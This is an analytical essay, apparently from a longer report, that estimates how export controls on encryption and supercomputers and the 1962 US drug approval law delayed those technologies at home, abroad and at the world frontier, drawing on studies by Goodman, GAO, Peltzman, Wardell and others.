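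Encryption spread slowly after the controls ended in 2000. Encrypted connections did not make up half of the page loads measured in Mozilla's Firefox browser until around the start of 2017, and most people's email still has no encryption that would keep out the email provider. Use should have risen quickly if the controls had been the main obstacle, so cost, inconvenience and indifference evidently mattered a great deal. This evidence is imperfect, though, because companies are slow to replace software that other systems depend on. Some of the delay after 2000 may have come from insecure systems built while the controls were in force.

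The National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial" effect on the spread of encryption but that wide use was inevitable in the long run. It did not estimate the delay in years. It advised the government to relax the controls but keep some of them, to "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances and could see classified evidence, which makes its conclusion that the controls had an effect more credible, but outsiders cannot check it.

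### Export-grade keys and the flaws of 2015

Weak encryption stayed in use long after the law stopped requiring it. The 1992 arrangement also limited the public keys that protected the exchange of a secret key, generally to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because attackers can break them without trying every value. Many web servers still accepted these "export-grade" keys in 2015, when researchers disclosed two flaws called FREAK and Logjam. Both flaws let an attacker between a browser and a website force the connection to use a 512-bit key and then break that key.

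These attacks required export-grade keys, but the keys were not the only cause. FREAK also relied on a bug that made some browsers and other programs accept a weak key they had not asked for. Logjam exploited a flaw in the web's standard encryption protocol that let an attacker change the choice of key strength without either side noticing. Website operators could also have switched off the old options at any time after 2000. The weak keys existed because of the controls, but later programmers and operators share the blame for leaving them usable. The lasting harm to security at home and abroad does not add to the estimated delay.

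### Estimated delays

| Level and period | Delay abroad | Frontier delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, 1977–2000 | About zero | About zero | Publication dates, with some judgment |
| Separate security programs, from 1991 | Months at most | About zero | The spread of PGP |
| Strong web browsers, 1996–2000 | Two to four years | About zero | Release dates and one assumption |
| Everyday use, to 2000 | One to five years | One to five years | Judgment |

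The estimate for algorithms requires judgment because research the rules discouraged would have left no record. The browser estimate assumes that, without the controls, Netscape would have sold its strong version abroad at the same time as at home. This assumption seems safe because a single version would have been cheaper. The frontier delay for browsers is about zero because Americans could already buy the strong version.

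The range for everyday use is much less certain. Few members of the public had a reason to encrypt anything before the commercial web took off in about 1995, and the main restrictions ended in January 2000, so the controls could hold back a large existing demand for about five years. The low end is one year because people showed little interest in strong encryption even when it was available. If better products would have created demand in the 1980s, as the argument about fax machines suggests, the true delay was longer than five years. The frontier delay is the same as the delay abroad because American companies supplied most of the software both in the United States and abroad, and many sold the same weak encryption to everyone.

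## Export controls on supercomputers

Supercomputers were easier to control than encryption programs, which anyone could copy. A supercomputer of the early 1980s was a large machine that cost millions of dollars and needed its maker's engineers to keep it running. Manufacturers built only a few of each model, so officials could keep track of them. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that, for these reasons, the controls worked until the mid- to late 1980s.

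The supercomputer controls were less unilateral than the American rules on encryption. Japan, the main foreign competitor, agreed with the United States in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer exports. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the agreement less strictly than the United States did.

The controls became harder to enforce when companies started putting several cheap processors into one office computer. Officials then had to distinguish supercomputers from products that thousands of businesses were buying.

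### MTOPS and the rising limit

In 1991 the two governments agreed to define a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate this from the hardware's design, using the number of operations each processor could perform per second and the length of the numbers it worked on. The speed is theoretical because no real program keeps every processor busy all the time. For scientific computers, one MTOPS is roughly one megaflops, or a million calculations per second on numbers with decimal points.

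The first limit was 195 MTOPS, slightly more than the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. By 1993 some office workstations exceeded the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the Commerce Department, reports that an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise it in February of that year. The administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS in September 1993 but agreed with Japan on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

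In January 1996 the administration divided the world into four tiers. Companies could export to Western Europe and Japan without a license, but could export almost nothing to countries such as Iran and Libya. The second tier, which included Latin America and much of Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. China, India and Russia were in the third tier, where civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but military buyers only up to 2,000.

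The first two limits in the table defined a supercomputer. Under the later ones, civilian buyers in China, India and Russia could buy computers up to the listed speed without a license.

| In force from | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded the limit by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The largest workstations reached 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 |
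| January 1996 | 7,000 | Goodman and colleagues expected 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Manufacturers expected to sell 26,000 widely by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | A popular server with 32 processors reached 190,000 by early 2002 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | New desktop computers had 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |

The limit rose twice more, by smaller amounts, between 1996 and August 2000. Widely sold multiprocessor machines went from about 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995 to an expected 26,000 in early 2001, doubling in speed every two years or slightly longer on average. Such machines would therefore have reached a limit set at twice their speed in about two years.

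By 2000 officials were setting the limit by asking manufacturers what they expected to sell in the next six months. Such a limit could stop a country from buying the largest computers, but not those already on the mass market. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in January 2001 Clinton favored ending the controls but kept them because a 1997 law required them. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate such controls agreed to replace MTOPS with another measure of speed.

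### What the 1995 study counted as controllable

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on supercomputers make sense only if some important military work requires a very fast computer, a country of concern has the skill to do that work, and officials can control who gets the computer.

The study used these conditions to find a range for the limit. The bottom was the speed of the fastest computer that officials could not control or that countries of concern already had. The top was the speed at which the next important group of military applications began. Setting the limit below this range would burden companies for no benefit, and setting it above would let buyers run those military applications.

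The researchers considered a computer hard to control if it was small and cheap, dealers sold it in large numbers, and its owner could upgrade it without help. Silicon Graphics sold one model with two processors for $128,000 or with 18 for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the two-processor version legally and add processors later, perhaps without the manufacturer finding out.

They assumed that a computer model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when many copies were in use and the first owners were reselling theirs. This put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The military applications they examined fell into two groups, starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. In 1995, a control threshold could therefore be set between roughly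 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but they forecast that uncontrollable machines would be fast enough for both groups of applications by 2000.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, found the study's evidence thin. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) summarizes the study as concluding that computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive to control. GAO objected that the researchers had not calculated this expense. They also gave no clear number of machines at which tracking becomes impractical, since companies' estimates ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The two-year assumption is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the researchers had only about three months for the whole study.

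Exports after 1996 suggest the old limit had held some buyers back. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, from its investigation of technology transfers to China, counts 23 American computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS exported to China without a license in 1996 and 123 in 1997. Companies planned to export another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Some of the increase must have come from falling prices and China's economic growth, but many of these buyers would previously have needed a license.

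Other buyers evaded the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licenses, and moving them to a civilian center took two years of negotiation. This case doesn't show that diversion was easy or common. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers past the limit.

### Foreign suppliers and computer clusters

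In *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), GAO also found almost no foreign availability. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, while one German and one British company sold mainly in Europe. The Japanese, German and British governments had controls similar to the American ones. American manufacturers could not name any sale in China, India or Russia that they had lost to a foreign competitor.

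This is consistent with Goodman and colleagues, who expected American computers themselves to reach forbidden buyers through dealers and resale. The Commerce Department made a similar argument when it called foreign availability a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. GAO's finding still matters for estimating the delay, because it means that a buyer refused an American computer usually had to smuggle one or build one.

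Supercomputers became much easier to build with clustering, which connects many ordinary computers by a network and divides a problem among them. Each computer can be well below the export limit even if the whole cluster is far above it. By May 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The limit when GAO wrote was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, and officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters.

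But a 70,000-MTOPS cluster could not do everything that a 70,000-MTOPS supercomputer could. In the mid-1990s, the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, in both how much data they carried and how long it took to arrive. Slow connections matter little when each computer can work on a separate part of the problem, as in image analysis. In a weather forecast, the calculation for one region depends on neighboring regions, so processors in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Goodman and colleagues cite tests in which many programs ran faster as workstations were added, up to 8 to 12, but gained little from more.

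Clusters were also harder to run than to build. The Los Alamos officials said that without a vendor's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A country that used clusters to get around the limit could reach a high theoretical speed almost immediately, but still needed time to write software and train people.

### India's Cray and the PARAM

India is usually said to have built its own supercomputer because the United States refused to sell it a Cray. *C-DAC's PARAM* (Kuvelkar, 2019) states that India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 after being denied a Cray for weather forecasting. Accounts disagree about which model the United States refused to sell.

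India's weather service did get a Cray X-MP, installed in 1986 according to Goodman and colleagues, but the conditions attached to it kept other scientists from using it. In Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, a former official of the Indian space agency recalls that an American-appointed gatekeeper watched who came in and what they ran.

Another sale failed after Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990. American officials spent two years disagreeing about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up in December 1992 (Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). By then C-DAC was already selling its own computer, so this second refusal cannot have started the Indian program.

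C-DAC delivered its first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the work took three years, 300 person-years of labor and 370 million rupees, and that an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. India spent somewhat more than the price of one Cray, but could then build as many PARAMs as it wanted.

India's PARAM used transputers, processors from the British company Inmos with built-in connections that made it easy to join many of them. The American embargo did not cover them because they were British. In 1992, the PARAM 8600 added the i860, a processor that the American company Intel sold commercially. American rules restricted complete supercomputers much more effectively than the chips needed to build them.

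Auerbach reports that Cray's best models were far more powerful than any PARAM. The latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore, but that Cray was based on 11-year-old technology. Auerbach also reports that a PARAM cost $350,000, but does not say that this was the price of the machine with 28 times the power. A PARAM could have as many as 256 processors, so the price may have been for a smaller machine.

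The PARAM's theoretical speed also overstated its practical performance. The PARAM 8000 had a peak of 1,000 megaflops with 256 processors but sustained only 100 to 200 on actual work. Programmers had to adapt their software to run on many processors at once, and C-DAC employed more than a hundred software developers, largely for this purpose.

The PARAM was still useful. The Indian space agency had needed eight hours to process one satellite radar image on a VAX-11/780, and a PARAM with eight nodes took 40 minutes. The VAX was a 1977 design, so the comparison is little guide to how the PARAM would have done against a modern Cray. But Indian engineers could use the PARAM for any purpose without outside approval.

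By October 1993 C-DAC had sold 20 PARAMs in India and four abroad, to a Russian institute and to universities in Canada and Germany. Goodman and colleagues counted more than 30 installations by 1995, including some in Britain and France. The exports show that foreign researchers found the PARAM good enough to buy, but C-DAC exported too few to threaten American companies' position in the world market.

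India had a usable machine about three years after C-DAC was founded. Without the licensing dispute, the Bangalore institute might have had its Cray in 1990, only about a year before the PARAM arrived.

India took much longer to match the world's fastest computers. The Cray-2 passed 1,000 megaflops in 1985, six years before the PARAM 8000. An American machine passed a million megaflops, or one teraflops, in late 1996, and C-DAC delivered a computer with a peak of about one teraflops six years later, in December 2002. The export controls can't have delayed India by more than six years at either level, because India had nothing to buy until the American machines existed. They probably caused less delay, since India might not have been able to afford the world's fastest computer as soon as it was built.

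A usable machine may have been enough for military purposes. In 1998 the US Energy Department judged that India could use computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in its nuclear weapons program, now that India had data from that year's tests. Department officials believed that PARAMs could reach about 2,000 MTOPS, although India did not let them check. C-DAC gave a much higher figure for its newest model, the PARAM 10000. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) describes it as capable of 100 billion operations a second, or roughly 100,000 MTOPS.

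Americans drew opposite conclusions from the case. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said the policy had worked, since India had to build its own computer. A Cray official replied that the government had created a competitor. Both could be right, because the controls forced India to spend time and money on a weaker machine, which then took some sales from Cray.

### Intel's chips, Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

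In 1978 China's National University of Defense Technology in Changsha began work on a supercomputer similar to the Cray-1, and the machine passed official tests in 1983. Chinese engineers later relied heavily on foreign processors. In the late 1990s the House Select Committee concluded that China had no real supercomputer industry, although it had assembled several fast machines from American chips.

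By 2013 the same university had built the fastest computer in the world. Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 petaflops (33.9 billion megaflops) on Linpack, the equation-solving test used to rank supercomputers. The machine used about 80,000 Intel processors, and its builders planned to use newer Intel chips to raise its peak speed from 55 petaflops to more than 100 by around 2015.

The United States refused Intel a license to supply the chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and several Chinese supercomputing centers on its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license for American products. The department said it believed the Tianhe machines were being used in nuclear explosives work. This kind of control depends on the buyer, so an American company could still sell the same chips to other Chinese customers.

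In June 2016 another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops on Linpack and a peak of 125. Its 40,960 main processors were all Chinese designs, each with 260 cores, or processing units. TaihuLight took first place only 16 months after the Entity List decision, but that timing alone does not show that the denial caused China to develop its own chips.

Most of the work must have started before the denial. A different Chinese organization built TaihuLight, and its processors came from a family that Chinese engineers had been developing since the mid-2000s. In 2011 China completed a smaller supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, with about 8,700 processors from that family. Sixteen months is also very little time to design a new processor, manufacture tens of thousands of them and build the computer. The denial may have brought the project more money or attention, but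 it cannot have been the reason the project began.

The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the denial's effect. The university replaced some of the Intel chips with its own processor, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine appeared in the world ranking in June 2018 with a peak of about 100 petaflops, two to three years later than planned. The Matrix-2000 had probably been in development before 2015, because the university presented the design publicly in July of that year. If the university had started only after the denial, the upgrade would presumably have taken longer.

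TaihuLight was also a less complete replacement than its ranking suggests. In 2016 it scored lower than the original Tianhe-2 on a different test, which depends more on moving data than on raw calculation. Scientists whose programs also depended more on moving data might have preferred the Tianhe-2 upgrade that China did not get.

### Target delay and frontier delay

| Technology | Target delay | Frontier delay |
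|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessor workstations in the 1990s | Up to about two years | About zero |
| A usable parallel supercomputer in India | One to three years | About zero |
| A match for the world's fastest computer in India | Six years at most | About zero |
| A computer with a 100-petaflops peak in China | Zero to one year | Zero to one year |

The first estimate uses the two years assumed by Goodman and colleagues as the longest a determined buyer would have had to wait. For the usable Indian machine, the low end of the estimate is the wait at the Bangalore institute, and the high end is the delay if other scientists could have had a Cray as early as 1988.

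The frontier delay in the first three rows is about zero because American and Japanese companies kept developing faster computers while the controls were in force. Lost sales could have reduced their research budgets, but those sales appear to have been small. Even in 2004, after the limits had risen a great deal, China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components.

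The 2015 denial is different because the United States was withholding parts from China when China already had the world's fastest computer. If the Tianhe-2 upgrade had been finished at the end of 2015, the world would have had a 100-petaflops computer about six months before TaihuLight appeared. An earlier finish could have made the gap as long as a year. But large computers are often late. If the upgrade would have slipped to mid-2016 even with Intel's chips, the denial did not delay the frontier.

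## Drug approval in the United States after 1962

Drug approval, unlike an export control, restricts sales at home. No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and in 1962 Congress made approval much harder to get.

The law fairly clearly delayed many medicines for Americans, but it is harder to tell whether it also delayed them elsewhere. It could have, because the United States was such a large part of the world market that a company might not develop a drug at all if selling it there became too expensive.

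### What the 1962 law added

Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The agency had up to 180 days to reject the drug, and it had little control over how companies tested drugs on patients.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. Critics complained that companies patented minor variations of old drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman quotes a drug company's former medical director, who testified that companies "market so many of their failures." Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on these complaints without thalidomide, which caused birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe.

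The old law had kept thalidomide off the American market. *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Ceccoli 2002) describes how the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly pressed the manufacturer for more safety data. But some American doctors had already received the drug to try on patients, and few rules covered such trials.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the FDA's deadline and let the agency change or stop human trials. A company had to submit its animal results and its plans before testing a drug on people. Advertisements could claim only effects that the company had proved to the FDA.

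Two drug researchers cited in a Cato Institute article (2024) think thalidomide could have reached the American market even under the new law. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) notes that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the drug's effects. The rules on trials could still have reduced the number of women who took it before anyone knew the danger.

Approval became much slower after 1962. Using data they call crude, Grabowski and colleagues put the FDA's average approval time at 7 months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967 onward. They estimate that the whole process, from first spending to first sale, took about 2.5 years in the mid-1950s and 8 years by 1970.

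### Wardell's comparison with Britain

Companies might have tested drugs for longer even without the 1962 rules, so a slower process in the United States does not by itself show that the rules delayed drugs there. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, therefore compared the United States with Britain, which began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

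Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* gives results for 180 drugs, from nine areas of medicine, that went on sale in at least one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971. A "drug-year" is one year in which a drug was available in only one of the countries.

| Where the drug was available by the end of 1971 | Drugs | Average lead | Drug-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years | 120 |
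| Both countries, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years | 59 |
| Both countries, same year | 14 | None | 0 |
| Britain only | 77 | 3.3 years so far | 256 |
| United States only | 21 | 3.2 years so far | 68 |

For the 82 drugs that reached both countries, Americans waited on average about nine months longer than Britons. Including the 98 drugs that had reached only one country by the end of 1971, and counting their waits up to that date, raises the difference to about 17 months. Some of those waits continued long after 1971. But some of the drugs sold only in Britain may have been little better than drugs Americans already had.

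The lag varied a lot by type of medicine. It was clearest for heart, lung and digestive drugs and for diuretics. For cancer drugs, Britain and the United States each had a similar number that the other lacked. Americans got cromolyn sodium, a new kind of asthma drug, five and a half years after Britons, and 55 other countries had it first.

Launch dates also do not reflect delays in approving new uses for existing drugs. Propranolol was already on sale in the United States for certain heart rhythm disorders, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. American doctors could still prescribe it for these conditions, at some risk if a patient sued.

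Wardell and Lasagna's most striking example is nitrazepam, a sleeping pill in the benzodiazepine class that is much safer in overdose than barbiturates. Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill for five years before the FDA approved its first, flurazepam, in 1971. Wardell and Lasagna estimate that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills over five years. Nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping-pill use in New Zealand by 1971, so they judge that a safer pill could have prevented a third of these deaths, or roughly 1,200.

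The five-year delay is better established than the number of deaths. The death estimate assumes that Americans would have switched pills as widely throughout the five years as New Zealanders had by the end, and that people who switched would have been as likely to take an overdose as people who didn't. American doctors could have prescribed Valium, another benzodiazepine, for sleep, although the FDA had not approved it for that use.

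The 1962 law did not cause all of the observed lag, so the home delay from the law alone was probably shorter. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that GAO studied FDA approvals and thought that changes in law or regulation could fix some of the causes of the lag, but that fixing most of them required the FDA and the drug companies to work better.

### How the American lag closed

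Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, and the FDA then set up a faster process for important new drugs. By the mid-1980s, reforms had cut average approval times for these drugs by as much as 40 percent, to 19 months, according to Gieringer. But Ceccoli reports that studies generally agree the lag lasted at least until the mid-1990s.

A 1992 law allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that the FDA aimed to review standard applications in ten months and urgent ones in six. By 2010 the fees paid for 62 percent of the cost of processing applications.

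Foreign rules had also become more like American ones. Since the 1990s, regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan have worked to agree on the evidence they require, so a company can submit much the same file to all three. By 2014 Danzon and Keuffel no longer considered approval rules a major reason for different launch dates in the United States, Britain and Germany.

Americans now usually get new drugs first. The FDA reported in January 2025 that about two-thirds of the 50 novel drugs its main drug center approved in 2024 were approved in the United States before any other country. One reason is that many governments base their drug prices on prices abroad, so a company may delay launching in a low-price country to avoid lowering its prices elsewhere.

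Although the American lag behind Europe has ended, the rules may still delay drugs. If every large market requires the same long trials, a drug may reach all of them late, and comparing launch dates will not reveal the delay.

### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

A drug that no company develops has no launch date in any country. To estimate how many drugs were missing, Peltzman modeled how many drugs companies would have introduced under the pre-1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before.

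In the model, drug companies want to have a certain number of formulas on the market, which depends on how large they expect the market to be. They judge its future size from the number of prescriptions sold and the amount spent on doctors about two years earlier, since developing a drug took about two years before 1962. Each year they introduce enough new drugs to close part of the gap between the number they want and the number that already exist:

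new drugs this year = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already developed)

Peltzman fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about 0.67, so if companies wanted 60 more drugs than already existed, they would introduce about 40 that year. He then put the actual prescriptions and medical spending of later years into the model, and added each year's predicted drugs to the number already developed.

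Peltzman's model predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual average was 16, and he attributed the entire difference of 25 to the new law.

The model explains about 80 percent of the variation before 1962, but 15 years of data are not much for estimating four parameters. It also does not account for how hard it was to discover new drugs, so it cannot rule out the possibility, raised by Grabowski and colleagues, that good research opportunities were running short.

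Gieringer notes that the slowdown began months before the amendments took effect. New drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman's model attributes nearly all of that earlier fall to market conditions, which makes it less damaging to his argument. But introductions did not recover after the amendments, so his argument also depends on the model being right that they would have recovered without them.

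### Were the missing drugs any good?

The 1962 law was supposed to keep out ineffective drugs, so some decline in new drugs was intended. Peltzman used ratings from hospitals, state assistance programs and the American Medical Association to estimate how many new drugs were ineffective. Grabowski and colleagues report that less than 10 percent were rated ineffective, both before and after 1962. Removing them could explain only a small part of the 60 percent fall.

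The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* reproduces four assessments that the agency presented or the government commissioned between 1971 and 1974. They differ widely on which drugs were important, with one listing 21 for 1959 and another listing 4. But in all four, the average number of important new drugs per year fell after 1962, by 17 to 32 percent.

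That fall is real but much smaller than Peltzman's. Sales give a less favorable picture. Grabowski and colleagues found that drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 had 20 percent of the prescription market by the end of the period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 had 5.5 percent. The share should have fallen less if the missing drugs had mostly been minor ones. But sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, since a very important drug for a rare disease can sell little.

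### Britain as a comparison for research costs

In the 1960s new drugs became scarcer in Britain, France and West Germany as well as in the United States. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that an American law could not explain a decline in four countries, and that science had temporarily run out of easy discoveries.

Grabowski and colleagues tested this by comparing how many new drugs American and British laboratories produced per dollar of research. For each country, they counted only drugs discovered in that country's own laboratories. A shortage of good ideas and fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries, and thalidomide had harmed Britain directly.

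| Period | Research spending per new American drug | Research spending per new British drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | $4.3 million | $2.5 million |
| 1966–70 | $25.6 million | $6.9 million |

In 1963 dollars, research spending per drug rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Schmidt was therefore partly right, because something other than the American amendments was probably making drugs harder to develop in both countries. But this shared cause does not explain why American costs rose twice as much.

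The researchers estimated that British productivity had fallen by about 15 percent a year. To separate the two effects, they assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate without the amendments, and attributed the rest of the American decline to the amendments. Different versions of the calculation implied that the amendments had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

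If research spending had not changed, that increase would have eliminated 44 to 57 percent of new American drugs. Peltzman's estimate was 61 percent. The estimates are surprisingly close given how different the methods are, but they only partly confirm each other. The only British data from before 1962 were for 1960 and 1961, so one unusual year could have distorted the result.

The comparison could also understate the law's effect, because American rules also affected British companies and Britain tightened its own rules in 1963. It leaves out research companies gave up because it had become less profitable.

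*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) uses evidence from newer changes in regulation. The FDA's monthly approvals of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, rose from 54 in the two years before May 2017 to 73 in the next two. Mulligan estimates that cheaper copies discourage some innovation, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose.

Mulligan also finds very large benefits from the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. He argues that one harm of waiting is that people turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's control. These findings support Peltzman's view that delay can do substantial harm, but they do not test the estimate of 25 missing drugs a year, because generic drugs already exist and the pandemic was an exceptional case.

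### How one large market can affect development everywhere

A company pays to discover and test a drug once, then sells it in many countries. It will develop the drug only if expected worldwide sales exceed the cost. Danzon and Keuffel estimate that the United States accounted for almost half of the world's drug revenue in the early 2010s, so American rules have an unusually large influence on that decision.

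Suppose a drug costs $70 million to develop and would earn $50 million in the United States and $50 million elsewhere, for a profit of $30 million. If American regulators require another $40 million of trials, selling everywhere would lose $10 million, and skipping the United States would lose $20 million. The company drops the drug, so patients in other countries don't get it either.

If the United States had provided only $10 million of the $100 million in sales, the company could have skipped the American market and still made $20 million. Only Americans would have gone without the drug. Companies can also launch late in a market with demanding rules, as some have done with AI products in Europe.

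Export controls have only a weak version of this effect, because a company that loses some foreign customers can still sell at home and to allies. For the American supercomputer makers, the lost sales were small. A costly approval rule in the largest market, by contrast, affects a company's most important sales.

Some evidence suggests that American drug rules reduced the number of new drugs introduced abroad in the 1960s. American companies made 38 to 47 percent of prescription drug sales in Britain between 1962 and 1974. Grabowski and colleagues found that introductions of American-discovered drugs in Britain fell sharply during the 1960s, and that this was a major reason for the overall fall in drug introductions there. Part of the decline abroad that Schmidt blamed on science may therefore have come from the American law.

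Later evidence shows the same mechanism working in the other direction. In 1983 the United States offered tax credits and seven years of protection from similar competitors to companies that developed drugs for rare diseases. The number of these drugs grew more than fivefold between 1979 and 1998, while the number of other drugs less than doubled. The increase somewhat overstates the effect, since companies sometimes got the benefits for a narrow use of a drug they would have developed anyway. *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) presents further evidence that the rewards a country offers for new drugs affect innovation beyond its borders.

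### Trials and launches abroad

Companies partly avoided the 1962 law by launching drugs abroad first. Before the law, they usually introduced American discoveries in the United States and then exported them. Afterward, a growing share of them reached Britain first or were introduced only there.

The change took years, partly because American law also prohibited the export of drugs that the FDA had not approved. A company that wanted to sell such a drug in Britain had to make it outside the United States. The export ban therefore helps explain why companies built factories abroad instead of exporting. Companies also had reason to expand abroad because foreign drug markets were growing faster than the American one, as the National Academies found, but market growth alone does not explain why they manufactured there.

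Moving trials abroad was less useful because the FDA historically did not accept foreign trials as proof that a drug was safe and effective. A company had to repeat them on American patients before it could sell the drug in the United States, the largest market. Foreign trials could therefore bring an existing drug to British patients sooner, but they did little to make an unprofitable drug worth developing.

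### Harms that the rules prevented

A delay can also protect people, because a drug's dangers may emerge in other countries first. Gieringer compared the largest drug accidents between 1950 and 1980 to estimate how much Americans had gained from delay. The three worst involved thalidomide; a concentrated asthma inhaler, which killed about 3,500 people in Britain and elsewhere; and clioquinol, a diarrhea drug that injured thousands in Japan.

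Thalidomide, the concentrated inhaler and clioquinol are not good evidence for the 1962 amendments. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the older law, and Gieringer estimates that the drug could have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 people if the agency had approved it. Nobody had applied to sell the concentrated inhaler in the United States, and clioquinol was already on sale there.

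The heart drug practolol led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain between 1969 and 1975. Americans could not buy it, because propranolol was still the only drug of its type sold in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the country had lost more than it gained from its caution, but they probably wrote too early to count most of these injuries.

Gieringer reaches the same conclusion with much larger numbers, estimating that a one-year delay to all new drugs would cause 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade. The estimate relies on his own best guesses about how much drugs had reduced deaths from each disease, and on the assumption that delaying a drug's approval delays all its benefits by the same amount of time. It shows that a short delay to a very good drug can do more harm than a rare accident. However, most of the drugs behind the estimate reached the market before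 1962, and it does not measure how many deaths the amendments caused.

### Estimated delays from the 1962 law

| Level and period | Home delay | Frontier delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both the United States and Britain, 1962–71 | Up to about nine months on average | About zero from the later American launch | Introduction dates |
| A benzodiazepine sleeping pill | Up to five years | About zero | Approval dates |
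| Total number of new drugs, by the end of 1970 | Three and a half to five years | Zero to two years | Models and rough worldwide shares |

The first two home delays are upper estimates because slow work by companies or the FDA could have caused part of the lag. The frontier delay is about zero in these rows because British patients already had the drugs. Any delay the law caused before the first British launch belongs in the last row.

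In that row, "level" means the total number of new drugs introduced since the law passed. If the law cut American introductions by 61 percent, eight years produced as many new drugs as about three years would have without it, a delay of roughly five years. The estimates by Grabowski and colleagues give a delay of 3.5 to 4.5 years.

The worldwide figure is much less certain. According to the foreword to Grabowski's book, the American rate of drug introductions was a little less than half of the worldwide rate before 1962 and a little more than a fifth in the following decade. Together with Peltzman's counts, this implies that worldwide introductions fell by roughly 10 to 25 percent. If the American law caused the whole fall, it had set the world back one to two years by the end of 1970. If the fall happened because the science had become harder and Europe had introduced new rules, the law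 did not delay the frontier at all. The delay could also have been longer than two years if introductions would have increased without the law.

As long as the law keeps the rate of drug development down, the world falls further behind where it would have been, whereas the delay from a one-time pause stops growing when work resumes.

### The 2001 limit on stem-cell funding

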